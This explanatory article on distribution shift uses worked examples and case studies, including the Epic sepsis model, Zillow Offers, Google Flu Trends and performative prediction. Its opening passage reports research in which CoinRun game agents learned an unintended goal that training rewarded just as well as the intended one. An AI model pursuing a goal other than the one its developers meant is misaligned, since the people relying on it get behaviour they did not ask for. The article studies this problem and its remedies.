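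Unlike with the image models, Langosco and colleagues saw the same wrong behaviour in CoinRun agents across several seeds. The task was still underspecified, because an agent that headed for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training. They explain that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier, a bias that would affect every copy. Agreement between copies is therefore not evidence that they learned the intended goal, although differences between them are evidence of underspecification.

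Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that too small a share may have no effect. If the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels, an agent that follows the wrong goal loses at most α in average reward. Training that accepts any agent within ε of the best possible average can therefore accept this agent when α is no larger than ε. For example, an agent that is wrong on 0.1% of levels could pass if training tolerates a shortfall of 1%.

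One remedy is to keep shifting training towards the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In simulated mazes, methods of this kind were more robust than training on a fixed mix of levels, though they sometimes failed. The approach assumes that developers can generate the levels where the goals conflict and reward the agent correctly on them.

### Choosing between models with equal scores

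When several models have the same held-out score, developers can choose between them by testing the behaviour they care about. Wen and colleagues used their small tests to pick one checkpoint that did well and a later one that did badly, then gave both the same further training in mathematics. The first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. The first also did better than the final checkpoint, but the evidence comes from only a few checkpoints of one model.

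A test like this helps only with the behaviour it measures. D'Amour and colleagues found that a copy's performance on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its performance on another, so the copy that does best on pixelated pictures may be only average on blurred ones.

Averaging all the copies does not remove the need to choose, because the average includes the copies that do badly on new data. When Wen and colleagues merged five checkpoints, the swings became smaller but did not disappear. Shah and colleagues discuss another option: keeping several models and asking a person to decide when the models disagree. This could help with the 50 image models, since pairs of them disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures but on only about 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. It would not help with the CoinRun agents, because they made the same mistake.

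Differences between seeds can also make one training method look better than another by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between these runs than it had with any tested change to the data or training method, and the extra control run invalidated five conclusions that had already been written down. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each method. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length.

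If the problem is underspecification, developers can often require the behaviour they want without losing held-out accuracy, because an equally accurate model with that behaviour exists. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, in which the time of a blood test partly reflects hospital routine. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the times performed just as well on the held-out test. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict ten-year survival. Some of their models predicted better survival at a more advanced stage of cancer, all else equal. The researchers asked clinicians which features should only raise or only lower the prediction, and built the answers into training without reducing performance.

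In the cow and camel example, preventing the model from using the background would have lowered held-out accuracy by 15 points. The size of this drop helps a developer tell the two problems apart. If accuracy barely falls without a feature, the model did not need it to fit the data. If accuracy falls a lot, the developer has to judge whether the correlation will last long enough to be worth using.

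## How changes in the world become prediction errors

Models also fail even when every feature they use is sensible. Fever is a good reason to suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a doctor or a model that relies on it will be wrong more often once a new virus fills the wards with feverish patients. How the errors show up depends on which part of the data distribution has changed. Some changes halve the share of alarms that are true but barely change accuracy.

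### Two ways to split a distribution

The rules of probability allow two ways of writing the distribution P of an input X and its answer Y:

P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X) = P(Y)·P(X|Y).

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for a given input. P(Y) is the frequency of each outcome, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs for a given outcome. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses these factors to define the kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), and concept shift, in its pure form, changes P(Y|X) but not P(X).

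According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), covariate shift is often the more natural description when a model predicts an effect from its causes, and label shift when it predicts a cause from its effects. A dry year changes how much rain falls on a wheat field but not how wheat responds to a given amount of rain, so a model that predicts the harvest from rainfall faces covariate shift. A measles outbreak changes how many children are ill but not the rash that the illness produces, so a model that predicts measles from the rash faces label shift.

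### Covariate shift

Suppose a model is right about 95% of the patients in group A and 70% of those in group B. If group A makes up 90% of the patients, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If the two groups become equal in size, overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, although the model's accuracy within each group has not changed.

The model may do badly on group B because the training data had few such patients, in which case more data from group B would help. Group B may also be harder to predict. If the records hold too little information about these patients, even the best possible model would get only 70% of them right, and removing unstable features would not raise that figure.

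A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to be ill. Covariate shift doesn't harm calibration if the model gives the right probability for every input, but most models are right only on average. Suppose that among patients with a 20% score, 18% of those from group A and 38% of those from group B are ill. If nine in ten of these patients are from group A, 20% are ill overall. If the mix shifts to half and half, 28% are ill, so the score understates their average risk.

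A change in the mix of patients can also make a larger share of a model's alarms false. Suppose the model raises 10 alarms for every 100 patients in group A and 30 for every 100 in group B, and 6 of the alarms per 100 patients are true in each group. If 900 of 1,000 patients are in group A and the rest are in group B, staff get 120 alarms, half of them true. If the groups are equal in size, staff get 200 alarms, and only 30% are true.

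It is hard to guess which changes in the mix will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* examined models at several hospitals and found that they transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way. Two of the hospitals had upgraded their blood test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, without causing a detectable shift. At another hospital, a change in how many tests staff ran for heart failure and blood clots did cause one.

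### Label shift

Suppose a test detects 80% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If 10% of a clinic's patients are sick, then among 1,000 patients the test flags 80 of the 100 sick ones and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so 47% of the flagged patients (80/170) are sick. If the disease becomes rarer and only 2% of patients are sick, the same test flags 16 sick patients and 98 healthy ones, and the share falls to 14%.

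Accuracy rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, because the test is better at clearing healthy patients than at detecting sick ones, and healthy patients now make up a larger share. Someone monitoring only accuracy would miss that doctors now get about six false alarms for every true one, up from about one.

The model's probabilities also become too high. Bayes' rule corrects them by multiplying each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new overall odds of disease to the old. Here that ratio is (2/98)/(10/90) = 0.184, so a patient with a 50% risk at the old rate has a risk of about 16% at the new one. A clinic that knows its new rate of disease can make this correction without retraining the model.

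A feature is stable if the probability of each label given that feature is the same everywhere. Label shift can break this condition. When a disease becomes rarer, a patient with a given symptom is less likely to have the disease, unless the symptom settles the diagnosis on its own. A rash can therefore be a sound sign of measles, and measles can cause it as often as before, without the rash being a stable feature.

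The change can also come from who visits the clinic. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a celebrity's diagnosis, after which people with few or no symptoms may come in for a check. The disease is then rarer among the people at the clinic, even if it is as common as before in the town.

### Concept shift

The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed what facts about a borrower or a shopper predicted. Suppose a lender's model classes 900 borrowers as safe and 100 as risky, and in a normal year 2% of the safe group and 30% of the risky group default. When restaurants and shops close, the borrowers still have the same jobs, salaries and payment histories on file, but now 10% of the safe group and 40% of the risky group default.

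If "safe" counts as a prediction of repayment, accuracy falls from 91.2% to 85%. Calibration gets much worse, because the model still gives the safe group a 2% risk when the true risk is 10%. Precision appears to improve, since 40% of the risky borrowers now default instead of 30%. But the model catches only 40 of 130 defaults, compared with 30 of 48 before.

A loan officer who used the same features would have made the same mistake. The direction of the error is also hard to predict, since relief payments or a pause on repayments could make the model too pessimistic. A shop's forecast of flour sales could fail in the same weeks, because customers stuck at home baking bread buy more flour than they otherwise would at the same price on the same date.

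### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose health-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

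The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the researchers tested, it raised an alarm in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Alarms on a random 18% of stays would have missed 82%. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 that doctors had not already treated with antibiotics in time, so even its correct alarms seldom gave doctors new information.

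Much of the gap between the two AUC figures probably comes from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Epic had also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. For the model's users, the effect is like concept shift, because the right answer for the same patient record can change with the definition.

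The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like surgical ink around a mole, an antibiotic order is a sign that a doctor already suspects something, so it helps the model predict the diagnosis but does little to help doctors make it earlier.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier validations of the first version elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally scored lower and less consistently in real hospitals than in the company's own reports.

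Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each site trains on its own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found, for each system, the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

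| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | True alarms at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site. But a hospital cannot simply use another's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases. The figures also illustrate label shift. In Oregon the model raised no alarm for 88% of patients without sepsis. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but the rate of sepsis were as low as MetroHealth's, the share of its alarms that were correct would fall from 26% to about 8%.

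Differences in patient mix probably explain some of the variation in AUC. At Emory and MetroHealth most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, but in Michigan only 39% did. Infections that start outside the hospital seem easier to predict than those that develop in patients who are already very ill.

Wong, Currey and colleagues left out sepsis cases that began in the first hour before a blood count was available, which was 30% of the cases in Michigan. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis depends on. That would inflate the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change after the switch. The study also can't isolate the effect of local training, because all four systems had trained the second version locally, and that version also had a new algorithm and a new definition of sepsis. Staff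 would still have to check between 21 and 35 alarms to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still using the first.

### A sepsis alert in the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attributed the excess alerts to a change in the patients that had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

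For example, suppose a simplified sepsis alarm goes off for every patient with a fever. A hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a fever. Forty of these have sepsis, and so do ten patients without a fever. Then 100 patients without fever or sepsis go home after routine surgery, and 100 COVID-19 patients with fever but no bacterial sepsis take their beds. The number of alarms rises from 100 to 200, and the share of true alarms falls from 40% to 20%. Accuracy falls from 93% to 83%, even though sepsis is as common as before and just as many septic patients have a fever.

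The name for this change depends on the model's inputs. If fever is the only input, the change is concept shift, because the right answer for the same input has changed. If the inputs also include a reliable COVID-19 test, it is covariate shift, because a new kind of patient has arrived. Adding the test result without retraining would not help much, because the model would still have no training examples of that kind of patient.

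Finlayson and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for the episode. The best numbers available are for how often the alerts went off. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

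Patient numbers had fallen by 35%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, according to the study. That could account for part of the rise. If none of the missing patients had had an alert, the share would have gone from 9% to 14%. The 410 additional daily alerts must have come from new patients or from higher scores, and some of them may have been correct. The study did not measure accuracy, so it confirms the extra work that nurses complained of but does not show how many of the alerts were false. Even when an alert was correct, the hospital's response may have suited the patient poorly, because it was designed for bacterial sepsis.

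### Why several shifts arrive together

One event usually changes several things. In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed within a few weeks which patients came to hospital, how ill they were and what a fever was likely to indicate. Similarly, a city hospital that takes over rural clinics gets older patients, different rates of disease and perhaps a different laboratory.

There is also a mathematical reason. Because both factorisations describe the same distribution, a change in one factor of one factorisation usually changes both factors of the other. In the example where the disease became rarer, the symptoms of sick and healthy patients stayed the same, so the change was pure label shift. But P(X) and P(Y|X) both changed. The share of patients who set off the alarm fell from 17% to 11.4%, and the probability of disease given an alarm fell from 47% to 14%.

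*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies what happens when covariate and label shift occur one after the other. The combined effect always has the form

Q(x, y) = P(x, y)·h(x)·g(y),

where h depends only on the input and g only on the answer. Setting g to 1 gives covariate shift, and setting h to 1 gives label shift.

For inputs with two values, the odds ratio therefore gives a simple check. It is the odds of sepsis with a fever divided by the odds without one. The division cancels h and g, so no combination of covariate and label shift can change the ratio. In the fever example, the odds were 40 to 60 with a fever and 10 to 890 without, a ratio of about 59. After the COVID-19 patients arrived, the ratio was about 20. Fever had become a weaker sign of sepsis, and adjusting for a new patient mix or a new sepsis rate would not have repaired the model.

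Calculating the odds ratio requires knowing which patients had sepsis, and a hospital often lacks that information when it most needs it. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. For example, if the clinic knows only that alarms have fallen from 170 to 114 per 1,000 patients, either shift could explain the fall equally well. Under label shift, 2% of patients are now sick and 14% of alarms are true. Under covariate shift, the probability of disease given an alarm is still 47%, and the clinic should expect about 75 sick patients per 1,000.

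The clinic has to investigate some of the alarms. If about 14 of the first 100 are true, it can rule out covariate shift as the only change. But *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) shows that a combined shift of the form above cannot be fully identified without labels from the new data or extra assumptions.

### Abrupt, gradual and seasonal change

An abrupt change can make a model's errors rise suddenly, without a period of small errors first. Epidemics cause such changes, and software often does too. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a hospital that switches to a new version of the international list of diagnosis codes, so a model trained on the old codes gets different inputs for the same patients. Routine updates to a record system can also change how it defines a variable, without anyone telling the people who maintain the model.

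Gradual change is harder to notice because no single month looks unusual. Finlayson and colleagues cite models of heart disease that became miscalibrated as more patients took statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. If statins cut everyone's risk by a quarter, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of 15%. The model would still rank patients in the right order, so its AUC would not change, but doctors who treat everyone whose predicted risk is above a fixed threshold would treat too many patients.

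*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured the effect of slow change in intensive care. The researchers trained a sepsis model on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. The model raised an alarm when it predicted a risk of at least 10%. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Spread over nine years, the increase in false alarms is less than one per 100 patients a year.

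Seasonal change reverses itself. Suppose the test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity looks for influenza, and 20% of coughing patients have it in January but 1% in July. Then 67% of its alarms are true in January and about 7% in July. A team that checked the test only in spring could badly misjudge how reliable its alarms are in both months. Data from several full years let a model learn the cycle, but they can also make it rely too much on the calendar, and then it will fail when an epidemic comes at an unusual time. The Google Flu Trends forecast missed swine flu, which Finlayson and colleagues list as an example of an unexpected event.

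### Zillow's home-buying programme

In 2018 Zillow, a US property website, started Zillow Offers, a programme that bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Its cash offers were based partly on an algorithm. Zillow (2021) announced in November 2021 that it would close the programme and cut about 25% of its staff. It had just reduced the book value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the quarter of the write-down.

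On Zillow's earnings call, executives blamed forecasting. They said the business depended on predicting prices three to six months ahead and staying within two percentage points of breaking even. The pandemic had frozen the housing market for a time and then pushed prices up faster than ever before. Zillow went from gaining 5.76% on each home in the second quarter to expecting a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. This was a distribution shift, in which a house with the same rooms on the same street had a different resale value a few months later. The executives also admitted that they could not renovate and sell houses fast enough, which left the company exposed to price changes for longer.

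Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI and a former adviser to Zillow, gave a different explanation in GeekWire. Owners know things about their houses that an algorithm does not, such as a bad smell, so they tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low. Suppose half the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so the algorithm is unbiased overall. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by 2.5% on average for the houses it buys, which is outside Zillow's target. Tests on past sales would not reveal this, because they include houses whose owners would have refused the offer. Etzioni suggested that rising prices had hidden the overpayment until the market cooled.

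Etzioni had no inside information, but other researchers had seen similar risks before the closure. Stanford GSB describes a December 2020 working paper, based on sales from 2013 to 2018, that identified the trade-off between making fast offers and valuing houses accurately.

Investors who sued Zillow put more of the blame on its managers. A 2024 court order, which Zillow (2026) attached to its appeal to the US Supreme Court, summarises their allegations. They allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases more than doubled in a quarter. They also allege that the company cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then turned down work, so unsold houses piled up. A 7% increase could account for the whole expected loss of 5% to 7%, but only if managers applied it to most of the houses, and 7% is the most they allegedly added.

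The model and the managers may both have been at fault. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports an allegation that Zillow had missed its buying targets by June 2021 because the algorithm underestimated how fast prices were rising. If so, people corrected a model that had lagged behind a boom, and did so shortly before the market cooled. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports that a Bank of America study of more than 300 of the homes found large overpayments in some cities, which left the company vulnerable to even a mild slowdown. The overpayments fit all three accounts, since a lagging model, selective sellers and generous managers would each lead to overpayment.

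The courts have not determined how much of the loss came from the algorithm. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit allowed the investors to sue as a group, without deciding whether their allegations were true. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). Zillow admits no wrongdoing in the settlement, which a judge still has to approve. If the judge approves it, the question will not go to trial.

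## When people and platforms change the data

The homeowners who accepted Zillow's high offers and refused its low ones were reacting to the model's output. A forecast does not change the weather, and the physics behind rain will be the same next year, but patterns in data about people are less stable. People pick up new habits, and companies redesign the services that record those habits, usually for reasons unrelated to any model. People and companies also change their behavior in response to a model when its predictions affect their money or attention. Any of these changes can cause concept shift.

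### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the level of flu in the United States from people's searches. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which uses reports from a network of doctors to calculate the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness. Those figures arrive one to two weeks late, while Google could publish an estimate about a day after each week ended.

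The engineers began with weekly counts of the 50 million most common US searches between 2003 and 2007. A program ranked the searches by how closely each had followed the CDC's figures, and the 45 best became the model. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and the CDC, explain in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the model was a straight line on the log-odds scale. If P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that belong to the chosen set, then

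ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·ln(Q/(1 − Q)).

Once the engineers had fitted β₀ and β₁, the estimate depended only on Q. If β₁ is 1, the model estimates about twice as much flu when flu searches double, whatever made people search. The engineers also tested the model on a season left out of the fitting, and it did about as well as on the others. But every season in their data was an ordinary winter epidemic, so this test, like any held-out test, couldn't show how the model would do in conditions missing from the data.

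*The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science* by David Lazer and three colleagues, criticized the matching of 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by accident. If one unrelated search in 10,000 followed the flu figures closely, there would be 5,000 such searches for a model that used only 45. Flu also comes in winter, so other things people look up in winter can resemble signs of it. Lazer's team called the first version of Google Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector", and its engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball.

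In spring 2009 a new virus, H1N1 or swine flu, reached the United States, and Flu Trends missed its first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up how far each week's figure rose above the normal level for the time of year. The total for the wave was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's. Cook and colleagues traced part of the failure to the choice of searches. Searches for flu complications and their symptoms, including the misspelling "pnumonia", had made up 48% of the model's search volume, but people made fewer of them than expected during the pandemic. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official figures.

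Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 searches, mostly about flu symptoms. The new model's estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model's, but the engineers had included that wave in the new model's training data. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the team would keep updating the model every year, but the 2009 version stayed in place until the second half of 2013.

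Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. In the 2012–13 season, its estimate of flu-like illness peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure peaked at 6.1% three weeks earlier. Even so, Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures that season. The two series rose and fell together, so their correlation could not show that Google's estimates were far too high.

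Lazer's team compared Flu Trends with a simple model that used only the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year. The mean absolute error, in percentage points of doctor visits, was 0.486 for Google and 0.311 for the simple model. A model that combined both, and also corrected for Google's recent errors, had an error of 0.232. This was a quarter lower than the simple model's error, so the searches still contained information that the official data lacked. The correction was easy to make because when Google's estimate was too high one week, it was probably too high the next.

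### Media panic or a changed search engine

In an announcement quoted in *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020), Google's engineers attributed the errors in their flu estimates to "heightened media coverage on the severity of the flu season" and noted that early 2013 had brought more flu-related searches than ever before. On this account, healthy people searched for the flu because the news had worried them. *Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) offers some support for this explanation. It compared four cases in which Google greatly overestimated flu with accurate periods in the same countries, and concluded that search data become less reliable the more people's searches are influenced by other people.

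Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, gave reasons to doubt that the news was the main cause. In the first week of 2012, a year before the heavy coverage, the estimate was already about 65% too high. They also pointed out that the 2009 model had performed relatively well during two earlier media panics, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This second argument is weaker, because the model's training data included the bird flu winter and the first wave of swine flu, so only the autumn wave of 2009 was new to it. Its estimates for that wave were about a quarter too low, which is evidence against the idea that frightening news always pushes them up.

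The *Science* article puts more weight on Google's changes to its search engine. Google's blog reported 86 of them in June and July 2012 alone. In June 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up the flu might see a suggestion about treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. The searches that tracked Flu Trends' errors most closely were about treating flu and telling it apart from a cold, the searches these features would encourage.

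The timing of the suggestions fits, since the run of high estimates began that August. The diagnoses came too late to explain the errors of January 2012. Outsiders could not test either explanation directly because Google never published the 45 original search terms or its data on news coverage. The explanations also overlap, because suggested searches usually reflect what other people have searched for. News coverage may well have raised the peak in the winter of 2012–13, but it does not explain two years of high estimates.

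Google's 2013 revision reduced the effect of unusual spikes in media coverage, so it partly tested whether those spikes had inflated the estimates. Lazer and colleagues found that the following season's estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks and peaked about 30% above the CDC's. That was an improvement, but the revision had also lowered the estimates generally, by about 12% in the six weeks for which both versions were available. This would have reduced the overshoot whatever its cause. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015 without formally giving a reason.

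### What the searches were worth

Later work has found the search data more useful than Google's model. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, noted that the CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so health officials never have the final figures when they need them. They therefore measured the errors in the CDC's first published figures as well as in Google's estimates. Excluding the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were badly wrong, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times the CDC's, but its estimates came out several days sooner.

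Kandula and Shaman then corrected each Google estimate using the official and Google figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% in the other seasons and by 89% in 2012–13, although an estimate from the official data alone was still better that season. Adding the corrected figures to forecasts for one to four weeks ahead reduced the forecasts' error by about a fifth. They thought critics had judged Flu Trends as a replacement for official surveillance when its developers had meant it as a supplement.

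*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that constantly re-estimates the relation between searches and flu. Adding Google's data to past flu levels in this way cut the error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much recent history the model used. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, explain that the original Flu Trends added all its searches into a single total, so it could not reduce the weight of one search when people began to use it differently. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2024), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, use Flu Trends to study when a model is worth refitting, and conclude that simply keeping the old one is rarely reasonable.

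The link between having flu and searching for it is weak. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2020), in *Survey Data and Human Computation for Improved Flu Tracking*, surveyed 654 people who had agreed to let researchers track their browsing. Flu symptoms in a household raised the rate of flu-related searches by 57%, but this was only about five more in every million searches. Fathers made almost nine times as many flu-related searches when their children were ill, although the survey was too small to estimate this figure precisely. Mothers made many whether or not their children were ill, and so did people who search a lot in general. If more mothers or heavy searchers start to use a search engine, flu searches can rise even when flu cases don't.

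Wojcik and colleagues also had people sort the searches, which removed those about the news, such as "Obama sore throat". They then adjusted for differences between groups. The resulting model's forecasts one week ahead had about 10% less error than those of a strong model that used only past flu levels.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Flu Trends failed mostly because searches changed for reasons unrelated to the model, but a model can also cause the change. Economists had a version of this idea long before machine learning did. In 1976 Robert Lucas made an argument now known as the Lucas critique. He said that models fitted to past economic data could not reliably forecast the effects of a new policy, because the data reflected decisions people had made under the old one. He wrote that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". The standard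 example is the Phillips curve, an observed tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the model the role that policy has for Lucas. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. In ordinary training the data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) is the distribution that results once that model is in use. The error that matters is the *performative risk*,

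PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is an example (an input with its answer), ℓ is the loss and E is the average. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data that will test them.

Most organisations deal with this by retraining on recent data. Each new model θₜ₊₁ minimises average loss on D(θₜ), the data that the previous model brought about. A *stable point* is a model that already has the lowest average loss on the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same model.

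Suppose a music app predicts whether a listener will play a suggested song. The input x is +1 if the listener knows the artist and −1 if not, and half the suggestions are of each kind. The model's predicted probability of a play is ½ + θx, where θ is the model's only adjustable number. Without the model, listeners would play 60% of suggestions by artists they know and 40% of the rest. But the app gives songs with high predictions a better place on the screen, so the true probability becomes ½ + 0.1x + 0.3θx.

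Each retraining sets θ to match the latest data, so θₜ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.3θₜ. The first model, trained on data from before the app used any predictions, has θ = 0.1.

| Model | θ | Predicted plays, known artists | Actual plays, known artists | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.2340 |
| Second | 0.130 | 63.0% | 63.9% | 0.2308 |
| Third | 0.139 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 0.2299 |
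| Stable point | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Lowest performative risk | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable point solves θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, which gives θ = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. Retraining approaches it quickly because each round leaves only 30% of the gap. At the stable point, the predictions match what listeners do.

However, the stable point does not have the lowest error. The model with θ = 0.25 predicts that listeners will play 75% of songs by artists they know, when the true figure is 67.5%. Its average error is still lower than at the stable point, because its exaggerated predictions make listeners' behaviour more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. A company that minimised performative risk would steer its listeners towards artists they already know, even unintentionally.

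Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining reaches a stable point in general. Their condition uses three numbers. The first, ε, limits how strongly the data react: if θ moves by some distance, the distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. They measure the movement of a distribution by the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if both were piles of earth. The second, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its best model. The third, β, is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. If

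ε < γ/β,

then retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round shrinks the remaining distance to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If ε is any larger, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

The simplest failure occurs when people's reaction switches abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a traffic app predicts the chance θ of a jam on a bridge. If θ is at least ½, every driver avoids the bridge and it is clear. If θ is lower, everyone takes it and there is a jam. An app that predicts no jam causes one. After retraining, it predicts a jam with certainty, and the bridge is clear. The predictions keep alternating with each retraining, so no stable point exists. The prediction with the lowest performative risk is exactly ½, which is useless to a driver.

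A stable point can also be a poor result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which repeated retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from the truth, and then questions whether such a model is valuable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes retraining with a penalty on large changes from one model to the next, which helps with convergence but does not ensure that the resulting model is valuable.

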